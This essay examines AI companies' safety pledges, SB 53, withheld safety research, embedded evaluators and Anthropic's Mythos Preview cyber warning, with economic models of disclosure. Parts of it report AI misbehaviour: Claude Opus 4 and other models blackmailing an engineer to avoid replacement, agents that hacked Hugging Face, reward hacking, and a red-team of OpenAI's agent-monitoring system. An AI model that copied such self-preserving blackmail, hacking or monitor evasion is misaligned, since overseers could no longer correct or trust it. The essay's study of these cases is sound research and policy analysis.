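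The best evidence that the law has had this effect is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published shortly before SB 53 came into force. Anthropic wrote it to comply with the law instead of using its Responsible Scaling Policy. In Gallagher's account, the framework is much thinner than the policy and defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, where the state could not directly enforce them. A more charitable interpretation is that a company might keep its ambitions separate from its legal duties because the risk of a fine would otherwise discourage it from having any.

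The removal of the pause clause is weaker evidence, even though it came eight weeks after the law took effect. Anthropic had already moved its legal commitments into the other document, so it had little reason to weaken the Responsible Scaling Policy because of SB 53, and the reasons it cited were competitive. The law seems to have affected where Anthropic put its promises more than how much it promised.

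Companies also weaken promises when no law applies. Wildeford recounts that Google pledged in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, then removed that pledge in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics.

The fines are probably too small to explain much of the companies' behavior. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year, which is about $1 million every 26 minutes. A finding that Anthropic had broken its own safety policy could hurt it far more, by damaging its reputation or leading to lawsuits like the one against OpenAI. But the attorney general can bring such a suit under other laws, so a company could not remove that risk just by weakening its SB 53 framework. It would also have to stop making reassuring statements to customers, which few companies would want to do.

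OpenAI's conduct in 2026 partly contradicts the theory. After the Hugging Face hack, the company adopted expensive monitoring and asked California to require it by law. An embarrassing accident and the prospect of a lawsuit may have influenced OpenAI more than SB 53 did.

Lawmakers could set minimum standards to reduce companies' incentive to promise less. Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report, says that AI changes too quickly for this and that leaving the details to companies is arguably a strength of SB 53. Gallagher agrees that politicians should not write technical standards, but thinks companies should not write their own either. In American accounting, an expert non-profit body writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed something similar for AI, in which the government would set the goals and licensed private bodies would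 compete to develop ways to meet them.

Audits alone would not solve the problem. An auditor in Illinois will check whether a company follows its framework, and the vaguer the framework, the easier the audit will be to pass.

### A trial run for law, or a substitute for it?

Companies said they intended to follow the White House commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. Ee and O'Brien wondered in 2023 whether the commitments would become a basis for regulation or a way of blocking it.

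Wildeford argues that voluntary adoption gives safety practices a trial run, since a practice that has already worked is safer to put into law than an untested idea. Airlines, for example, adopted many safety practices voluntarily before American regulators made them compulsory. Voluntary practices can also affect court rulings. Judges often decide whether a company was negligent by comparing it with others in its industry, so a precaution that most AI companies take may become one that every company is expected to take. The history since 2023 fits this account fairly well. AI companies had no settled way of handling dangerous capabilities that year, and three years later California was enforcing a version of the one they had developed.

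Wildeford also sees a danger that companies will use pledges to look responsible and then abandon them. He doubts that AI leaves enough time for pledges to become law in the usual way, whereas aviation had decades to develop its standards.

The argument that the pledges substituted for regulation rests on what the laws leave out. The promise to stop was the most demanding part of the early frameworks, and SB 53 does not require it. Wiener says Newsom should have signed the stricter SB 1047, and the Hugging Face hack has strengthened that argument. According to Gallagher, the White House proposed in March 2026 to override state AI laws without requiring safety frameworks in their place. By December, Congress had still passed no frontier AI law, although companies were promoting bills of their own.

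Neither side can know what would have happened without the pledges. Newsom might have signed SB 1047 if companies had promised nothing, or California might have ended up with no law. By the time of the veto, all the leading American developers had signed up in Seoul. In experiments by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, this kind of wide participation weakened support for regulation. That makes the substitute theory plausible, but members of Congress and parts of the industry also opposed SB 1047 for reasons unrelated to the pledges.

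## What AI companies publish and withhold about risk

State laws require the largest developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents, but no law requires companies to release much of what they learn about their models. This includes the results of voluntary tests, weaknesses in their own safeguards and ways to fix them. *On closed-door AI safety research*, the 2025 LessWrong post on safety hoarding, lists several commercial reasons to keep such work private, besides the hope of a head start under stricter rules.

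### Reasons for silence

Business customers pay for reliability, so a reputation as the only safe company could be worth a lot. Safety methods also tend to improve products. A technique that stops a model from cheating on its tasks (reward hacking) makes the model more useful, and a competitor who reads the paper gets the same benefit without doing the research. A company might also hold back a good result until the public worries more about AI and would give it more credit. The author concedes in a footnote that this could backfire, because reputations take years to build and someone else may publish a similar result first.

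A company may also withhold research to avoid embarrassment. Suppose researchers find a method that catches most deceptive behaviour but doubles the cost of running a model. If the company publishes the method, critics will ask why it doesn't use it. Publishing a serious problem without a solution also looks bad.

A company protecting its lead would publish evidence of a risk and withhold the method that reduces it, while a company protecting its image would do the reverse. The first strategy was the most profitable in the earlier worked example. Outsiders who notice only that some research is missing can't tell which strategy a company is using.

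Companies may also leave safety research unpublished for innocent reasons, and the author thinks this is usually the case. Writing a good paper takes weeks that a team under pressure to ship a model may not have, and managers usually want researchers to apply a finding internally before explaining it to anyone else. A lot of safety work also consists of small engineering improvements that nobody thinks are worth a paper.

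Withholding is sometimes the responsible choice. Instructions for bypassing a released model's safeguards would help criminals, and a preliminary result might cause a false alarm. The researcher Alex Turner has suggested that models may learn to misbehave partly from training on text about misbehaving AI. That would be a reason to keep some studies out of training data, although the post's author doubts that it outweighs the benefits of publishing.

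Dual-use research, which could make models more capable as well as safer, is the hardest case to judge. If a company withholds a technique because it would speed up other developers, it may be protecting the public, its own lead, or both.

When a company withholds a safety technique, a competitor may release a dangerous model that the technique would have made safer, and outside researchers waste time repeating work they can't see. The post also mentions a possible benefit of withholding, because companies that can't copy a rival's methods have to build their own safety teams, which may then understand the methods better. That benefit seems small if the dangerous model comes out first.

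### What insiders report

Most of the evidence that AI companies withhold safety research comes from current and former employees, and the accounts from OpenAI conflict. Calvin French-Owen, a former engineer there, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work "isn't published". Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company published most of its research relevant to existential risk, but added that the average colleague might feel more pressure than Gao did. Steven Adler, another former employee, reported pushback on several projects that drew attention to such risks.

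French-Owen and Gao could both be right, because French-Owen was describing a large effort mainly on practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and biological weapons, while Gao was talking about a much smaller field. An anonymous former employee from the policy team said that getting approval to publish had become harder over the years, especially for a problem without a solution. But another anonymous former employee said that the Superalignment team, which OpenAI has since disbanded, had mostly been free to publish.

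In April 2025 Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the Financial Times that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers had to convince several members of staff before publishing. Former researchers said the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rivals such as GPT-4.

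A fixed embargo is much better evidence of strategy than a missing paper, which researchers may simply not have had time to finish. But many of the "strategic" papers were presumably about capabilities. The report shows that Google DeepMind withheld research for commercial reasons, and suggests less firmly that this included safety research.

A senior Anthropic researcher told the post's author in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when doing so hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. A second researcher said in 2025 that staff were generally very free to publish, but weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. Lack of time could therefore also explain why some research goes unpublished. Both researchers were describing their own employer, and neither account includes an example of a paper that Anthropic published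 despite commercial harm.

The post relies on seven people, four of them anonymous, and on the Financial Times' sources. This is enough to show that companies keep some safety research private, but it is weak evidence about their reasons. None of these people mentioned future regulation, so the head-start theory remains a guess about motive.

Companies can also share research with each other without publishing it. In March 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities of concern. From what is public, the agreement does not seem to cover methods for making models safer, which a company hoarding research would most want to keep to itself.

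### Scores, late cards and a private report

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. It had fallen to 40 by December 2025, according to Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025).

The fall happened partly because the researchers added harder questions in 2025, including some about how companies monitor the use of their models, and scored several secretive companies for the first time. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each got 14. According to a longer article of the same title by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, xAI and Midjourney shared nothing about their models' risks or the steps they took to reduce them.

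The index covers far more than safety, including training data and environmental impact, so a company can score badly and still be candid about dangerous capabilities. Companies also varied in how much they helped the researchers. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, that submitted their own reports. The researchers had to write the reports for the other six, including xAI and Anthropic, although Anthropic publishes more about risk than most of its competitors.

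Stanford HAI concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. The wide range of scores supports this, although the companies also have different customers and therefore different incentives. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) suggests that the leading American developers score in the middle because a low score would embarrass them and a high one would benefit them little. Unravelling would require the best of them to publish more to stand out, and so far few have had a reason to.

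System cards have sometimes been late or missing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, the equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a card in August. A company that launches a product before finishing its safety document is putting the launch first, but this doesn't show that it is hiding anything. SB 53 now requires a report with each new frontier model, so late or missing reports should become rarer.

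A report published on time can still give readers the wrong impression. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report stated that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with the private version that Anthropic gave to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private figures, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

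The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, so it was not false, but it left out most of the doubt. The omission mattered because faster AI research could bring dangerous capabilities sooner than anyone has prepared for. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had less reason to suspect this.

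Outsiders know about the discrepancy only because Anthropic showed METR the private version. A company that showed nobody its internal estimates could have written the same reassuring sentence without anyone noticing.

In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

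### The price of candour

The hostile coverage of the Claude 4 system card in 2025 discussed the model reporting its users, but journalists wrote even more about another test. In that test, Claude Opus 4 learned that the engineer about to replace it was having an affair, and it often threatened to reveal this. Both scenarios were artificial, and the card described the reporting behaviour as one of the model's "more concerning extremes", but many readers still concluded that Claude was unusually dangerous.

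Anthropic then ran a similar blackmail test on 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The original stories were therefore little evidence of how Claude compared with its competitors, since only Anthropic had published such a test.

It is less clear whether this hurt Anthropic. Its revenue grew quickly over the following year, and business customers don't seem to have left because of the headlines. The coverage may even have helped by showing that the company tested its models thoroughly. It may mostly have made things harder for the employees who have to argue internally for publishing the next unflattering result.

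Critics can give companies a reason to withhold information about risk. If they attack a company for a sloppy system card but ignore a competitor that published none, the competitor learns that publishing nothing is safer. Lyon and Maxwell found the same effect in their model of greenwashing. If the company that stops publishing is the leader, outsiders lose information about the most dangerous models.

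A weak model card, however, can mislead people in a way that silence does not, because it looks like evidence of safety, and critics who are too gentle with it will encourage more weak cards. A sensible compromise is to criticise the card in detail and also ask competitors what they found when they ran the same test. For example, someone who objects to a training accident that a company reported can also point out which rivals have not said whether it happened to them.

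Outside scrutiny of companies' risk reports will probably get harder. As models become more powerful, an honest report is more likely to lead a government to slow the company down, so companies will be more tempted to understate the risks. More of their argument will also rest on evidence they regard as trade secrets, so outsiders will have to trust someone who has seen it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

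In September 2026 Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment of its models and safety practices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on 12 September by pledging that his company would also give independent evaluators employee-level access. Both companies also agreed to independent evaluation in a White House accord. This is a rare case of one AI company's voluntary commitment prompting a competitor to match it, though the accord may have influenced OpenAI's pledge as much.

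Anthropic announced its arrangement with independent evaluators on 15 October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can look at the evidence and publish their conclusions. Sizov (2026) reports on the Ukrainian site InternetUA that six METR staff have company laptops and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams.

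OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms vary a good deal.

| Agreement | Access | What the evaluators may publish | What the company may take out |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with access similar to that of internal risk teams | Assessments of risks, incidents and practices; Anthropic has no veto | Information in narrow preset categories, such as customer data and model architecture |
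| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models and training records | Two reports; information from staff only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Results on released models only | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

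OpenAI can also ask for a delay before publication, under the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. Transluce, one of the evaluators, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks more like contract work than an independent assessment.

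The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most serious limit on Transluce. The models that hacked Hugging Face in July were still in internal testing at OpenAI. If Transluce found the same tendency in a similar model, it could tell the OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee, which will receive the unredacted findings, but it could not tell the public.

Transluce has some protection against pressure because it takes no payment from OpenAI and will report publicly which requests for access the company refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise treats the right to explain the limits of its work as essential. Such rights partly solve the problem in Dye's model, where a firm can hide bad news because outsiders don't know whether there is any. Once an evaluator announces that the company has removed evidence, outsiders know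 the evidence exists, but they still can't tell whether the company removed it because it was alarming or because it was useful to competitors.

METR has tried to narrow that gap by judging the redactions. Earlier in 2026, it read the full version of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed how much the company had removed and whether METR agreed with the stated reasons (METR, 2026).

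METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the study, a wider right than the narrow categories it had described in October. The study discloses that Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. Much of the evidence was also open to more than one interpretation, which makes it more important for other experts to see it.

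Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked for the unredacted study. Anthropic refused on 4 December in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). It accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off. Byrne replied the same day in a letter of the same title (Byrne, 2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He said that Anthropic's reasoning reinforces concerns that AI companies put competition with their peers ahead of public safety.

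OpenAI had already let outsiders publish an unflattering result. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, a researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits, tested the system that OpenAI uses to watch its internal AI agents for misbehaviour. They could read the company's code and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen of its staff. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report. The public version, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), appeared ten weeks after the exercise ended and describes several new vulnerabilities.

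OpenAI said it had since fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR had not checked this, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026). Keeping the full report private while engineers repaired the system was reasonable, since the report could have shown people how to defeat the monitoring. Because the findings were bad for OpenAI, their publication is better evidence of METR's independence than a favourable report would have been.

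Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. In early October OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, including Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information and told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the firings to METR. Korbak says a manager told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Another of the three, Jasmine Wang, says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email and that the company had given her permission to do so. The three wrote in an open letter that dismissals like theirs were "chilling" the company's open culture.

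OpenAI has not released its evidence, so outsiders can't judge who is right. The former employees feared that the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. Instead, OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the following month. But an employee who watched a colleague leave with a security guard may well be more careful about what to tell an evaluator, whatever the real reason for the dismissal.

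### How to tell strategy from delay

The possible explanations for silence lead to different predictions about who gets to see the research and when.

| Explanation | What outsiders would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | Flattering and unflattering results appear after similar delays |
| Fear of misuse | The company withholds the work from the public but shares it with other careful developers and with governments |
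| Protecting a lead | The company withholds methods from competitors but may show them to auditors who keep them secret |
| Protecting its image | Good results appear quickly, and bad ones appear late or never |

Testing these predictions would require a list of all the safety studies a company has finished, published or not. Suppose an auditor found that within a year a company had published 30 of its 40 studies with reassuring results but only 10 of its 40 with worrying ones. Lack of time could hardly explain the difference, but the auditor would still have to check whether the worrying studies were more dangerous to publish. The LessWrong post suggests audits of this kind under a confidentiality agreement. Evaluators with broad access to internal documents would be well placed to carry them out, but none of the 2026 agreements clearly includes this task.

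Sharing with competitors is the best test of whether a company withholds safety techniques because it fears misuse or because it wants to protect its lead. A company that worries only about criminals has little reason to hide a safety technique from another developer with good security. If companies extended the Frontier Model Forum agreement to cover such techniques, the theory that they hoard them to protect their lead would be much less plausible.

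Byrne's request for a confidential copy is a smaller test of Anthropic's stated reason for withholding the evidence, which is that it would speed up other developers. Sharing it with a committee of MPs would not do that unless the document leaked. To refuse again, Anthropic would therefore need a different justification, such as doubts about the committee's security. A second refusal would not prove that the company was protecting its image, since METR has already seen the evidence and was free to publish its main conclusions.

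The head-start theory also predicts that companies will guard their safety methods most closely in the months before a demanding law takes effect, and will have less reason to do so once competitors have caught up. The Illinois audits, which start in 2028, could make this worth measuring, but only if somebody starts recording publication delays well before then.

Internal records would be even better evidence. Historians learned why Philip Morris asked for regulation from documents that lawsuits forced it to release. California's case against OpenAI could eventually bring out similar evidence about what the company chose not to publish.

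## Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it did not plan to release to the public. It warned that the model could find and exploit flaws in software better than all but the most skilled people. It published test results to support this, but withheld the details of almost every flaw the model had found. Such a warning gives people time to protect their computers. It may also show competitors how far ahead the company is. European chemical makers interpreted DuPont's support for limits on CFCs in this way.

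### What Anthropic published and withheld

Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

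Anthropic was most concerned that Mythos Preview could turn such flaws into complete attacks, according to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which models tried to write working attacks, or exploits, for flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening for a way to run their own code on a remote machine, and had a working exploit the next morning.

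The model gained this ability through general improvements in coding and reasoning, not through training specifically for it, so other developers could expect their models to gain it too. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated in June that many companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

Project Glasswing was meant to let defenders use the model first. Anthropic's 11 launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase. Google also joined, although its Gemini models compete with Claude. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the free usage ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (small pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

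Anthropic had a good reason to withhold most of its evidence, because developers had not yet patched more than 99% of the flaws. Carlini and colleagues conceded that withholding it made some of their claims hard to verify. For several unpublished findings, they printed a hash, a short code computed from a document that changes if anyone alters the document. They promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw, so that readers could then check that Anthropic had the evidence in April. Few companies that withhold safety information offer anything comparable, though the hashes covered only a small part of what Anthropic said it had found.

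### How OpenAI and governments responded

Two weeks after the announcement, Sam Altman said on the Core Memory podcast that Anthropic was using "fear-based marketing", as Neowin reports in *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. OpenAI had itself withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, citing the risk of misuse, and released it that November.

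On 14 April, OpenAI had also expanded its own programme for defenders, Trusted Access for Cyber, to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams (OpenAI, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). The most closely vetted users could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model that refuses fewer security requests. OpenAI wrote that it did not think it appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", which sounds like a criticism of Anthropic's invitation list. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called GPT-5.4-Cyber "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos", but noted that the programme dated from February.

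Governments took the warning seriously. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of major banks to an urgent meeting about the risk, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Kevin Hassett, head of the White House's National Economic Council, said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release until officials "have figured everything out". The Bank of Canada met the country's main lenders that Friday.

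At the time, Anthropic was in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Federal agencies still wanted Mythos, as Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) describes. By the end of April, the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies bypass the label, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order under which developers may give the government access to their most powerful models 30 days before release. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* adds that agencies will develop classified tests of what the models can do in cyberattacks. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) notes that the order is voluntary and that its provisions cannot be used to create a licensing requirement.

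Observers disagree about how much Anthropic's warning influenced the order. The law firm A&O Shearman credits Mythos and a later OpenAI cyber model with "effectively reshaping" the administration's approach. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that concern about Mythos changed the approach very little, since even an earlier draft of the order had proposed only voluntary sharing. CSIS has the better case on the order's content, but the warning may still help explain why an administration that disliked AI rules issued an order at all.

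Ten days later, on 12 June, the government issued a binding directive that applied only to Anthropic. It barred foreign nationals from using the company's newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Anthropic had to switch them off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details, but that officials seemed to have learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same minor flaws without such a workaround. It also repeated that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair process set out in law. The government relaxed the controls on 30 June, according to Fortune (2026).

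The warning may have made officials quicker to see Anthropic's next models as dangerous, though nothing public shows that it did. If it did, Anthropic was the first company to suffer from the government's response to the risk it had warned about.

### Why a warning can speed up a rival

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) opens with the Mythos announcement and builds an economic model of safety warnings. In the model, a lab tests its AI and may find proof of a dangerous capability. If it does, it can publish a warning that outsiders can verify, or stay silent. Defenders who see the warning fix the weakness. A rival lab also sees the warning and chooses whether to keep its planned pace or speed up.

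The warning doesn't state how advanced the lab is, but the rival can guess, because advanced labs find dangerous capabilities more often. In Ding's numerical example, a lab with proof of a hazard has a 70% chance of being advanced, compared with 10% for a lab without proof.

Four quantities determine whether a lab with proof will publish it:

- *b* is the lab's return from warning. It includes the lab's share of the benefit from a lower accident risk, plus any outside reward.
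- *k* is the cost of preparing the warning, such as paying for independent checks and removing details that would help attackers.
- *K* is what the lab loses if the rival speeds up.
- *x* is the probability that the rival speeds up after a warning.

The lab warns if *b* is greater than *k* + *Kx*. In the example, *k* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 12, so the share of labs that warn is (*b* − *Kx*) ÷ 12. *K* is 3 for an advanced lab, which has a valuable lead to lose, and 1 for any other lab. Advanced labs therefore warn less often than other labs whenever the rival might react. *K* is a proprietary cost that depends on how the rival responds. It works against unravelling, because the labs with the most impressive technology have the strongest reason to stay silent.

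The rival gains 10 by speeding up if the other lab is advanced and nothing if it isn't. Speeding up lowers its payoff by 3, and a confirmed hazard lowers it by another 3 because rushing is then more dangerous. After a warning, the rival therefore speeds up only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that the other lab is advanced.

Suppose the return from warning is 4. If the rival ignored every warning, both kinds of lab would warn equally often and 70% of warnings would come from advanced labs, so the rival ought to speed up. If it always sped up, only 8% of advanced labs would warn, compared with 25% of the others. Advanced labs would then issue just 44% of the warnings, and speeding up would not be worthwhile. In equilibrium the rival reacts just often enough to keep that share at 60%:

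0.7 × (4 − 3*x*) ÷ [0.7 × (4 − 3*x*) + 0.3 × (4 − *x*)] = 0.6

This gives *x* = 0.606. For two labs with the same evidence and a reporting cost of 3, a warning is then worth 4 − 3 = 1 before the rival reacts. The advanced lab stays silent because it expects to lose 1.8 from the reaction, while the other lab warns because it expects to lose only 0.6. A real company would not choose its research schedule at random, but Ding shows that a similar result holds when rivals differ in how much it costs them to speed up.

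In the example, fixing the weakness lowers the chance of an industry-wide accident by 3 percentage points, while a rival speeding up raises it by 4. On average, a warning therefore makes an accident less likely if the rival speeds up after fewer than 75% of warnings.

| | Return of 4 | Return of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced labs with proof that warn | 18.2% | 33.3% |
| Other labs with proof that warn | 28.3% | 50.0% |
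| Warnings after which the rival speeds up | 60.6% | 100% |
| Change in accident risk, in percentage points | −0.024 | +0.077 |

The changes in risk are small partly because most labs in the example have nothing to warn about. Without any warnings, the chance of an accident is 3.6%. Ding chose all these numbers for illustration, so only the direction of the effects matters.

A higher return produces more warnings, but it can make them harmful. A lab's own interest in preventing an accident accounts for only 0.75 of the return in the example. The rest comes from outside rewards such as subsidies, legal protection or publicity. Without those rewards, a lab would warn only if it expected the warning to make an accident less likely, so voluntary warnings would always reduce risk. Modest rewards help by persuading more labs to warn. Risk is lowest when the total return is about 2.5, and warnings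 do more harm than good when it exceeds 4.95.

Altman's accusation has some importance beyond the quarrel between two companies because it concerns Anthropic's motive. Anthropic's decision to issue the warning is much stronger evidence that the warning made people safer if the company mainly wanted to prevent an accident than if it mainly wanted publicity. This holds even if every technical claim was true.

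### Where the model and the case differ

In Ding's model, the rival has to infer the lab's progress from the hazard alone, but Anthropic published its results, so rivals had little need to guess. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview describes a "striking leap" in its benchmark scores. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the model scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6, and that it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on several tests.

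Ding acknowledges this and also concedes that public records cannot establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. OpenAI's programme for defenders is poor evidence that it did. The programme began two months before the warning, and giving defenders wider access to an existing model is different from rushing to build a more dangerous one. OpenAI also said on 14 April that it was preparing for more capable models over the next few months, which suggests that those models were already in development.

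There is better evidence that rivals respond to news of progress in general. Ding cites OpenAI's account of its work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids. OpenAI started a targeted effort within days of hearing rumours that someone else had made a breakthrough. This case involved no safety warning, and solving a mathematical problem is much less dangerous than building a better hacking tool.

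The model also assumes that the rival can still catch up. If the lab's lead were too large to close, news of it would discourage the rival. Anthropic expected others to match Mythos Preview within a year, so the assumption seems reasonable here.

### Warning only the defenders

A lab could also tell defenders about a hazard without telling its rival. Ding adds a confidential channel that reaches fewer defenders, so a report lowers accident risk by 2 percentage points instead of 3. With the same outside reward as before, a confidential report is worth 3.75 to the lab, compared with 4 for a public warning.

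An advanced lab gives up 0.25 by reporting confidentially, but avoids an expected loss of 3*x* from the rival speeding up. The two options are equally attractive when *x* is 0.25 ÷ 3, or 8.3%. If the rival sped up more often than that, every advanced lab would report confidentially. Public warnings would then come only from labs that were not advanced, and the rival would have no reason to speed up. So the rival speeds up after 8.3% of public warnings, compared with 60.6% without a confidential channel.

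Accident risk now falls by 0.159 percentage points, more than six times as much as before. About a third of the advanced labs that report do so confidentially, but their reports account for less than a fifth of the improvement. Most of it comes from the public warnings, which are more numerous and now provoke the rival much less often.

Anyone who studied only the published warnings would miss this, because advanced labs still issue 60% of them. Ding therefore suggests comparing public warnings with confidential evaluation records held by an oversight body.

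Anthropic used both public and private channels. Before the announcement, many partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks and the company had briefed US officials. It also reported individual flaws privately to the software's maintainers. Unlike Ding's private channel, Anthropic's was open to at least one competitor, because Google was a partner. A public warning also had an advantage in April, because millions of organisations run vulnerable software and Anthropic could not have briefed them all privately.

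The June executive order comes closer to the disclosure channel in the theoretical model. It lets a developer show officials a dangerous AI model without announcing it, and it directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for finding and patching vulnerabilities, according to the law firm site WSGR Data Advisor. But the arrangement is tied to planned releases, so it is unclear how it would apply to a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not plan to release.

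In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion about secrecy. In Gan's model, if all labs publish their capability findings at once, none can get ahead, so they slow down to the pace they would choose together. Ding studies one lab hinting at its lead, while Gan studies every lab giving up its lead entirely. Publishing findings about hacking ability would be particularly risky, since criminals could read them too.

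### When rivals doubt the warning

Ding's rival believes the warning completely and may speed up anyway. Altman's remark points to a different problem, that a rival may think the warning exaggerates the danger. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, studies two competing labs that each have a private system for detecting risks. Each lab decides whether to take on a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

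Even a compelling warning can fail to make the labs act together, because each fears losing its place in the race and so sets too high a threshold of risk for acting. Selective disclosure can make this worse. A lab may publish only the most alarming part of its evidence in the hope of persuading its rival, but the rival knows that the lab has a motive to do this and may stop trusting the evidence they share.

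In this model, a warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify it independently. A rival that close is probably also best able to speed up, so the two models together imply a trade-off. A lab that warns early may not be believed, but waiting until its rival can check the claim may leave defenders little time to prepare.

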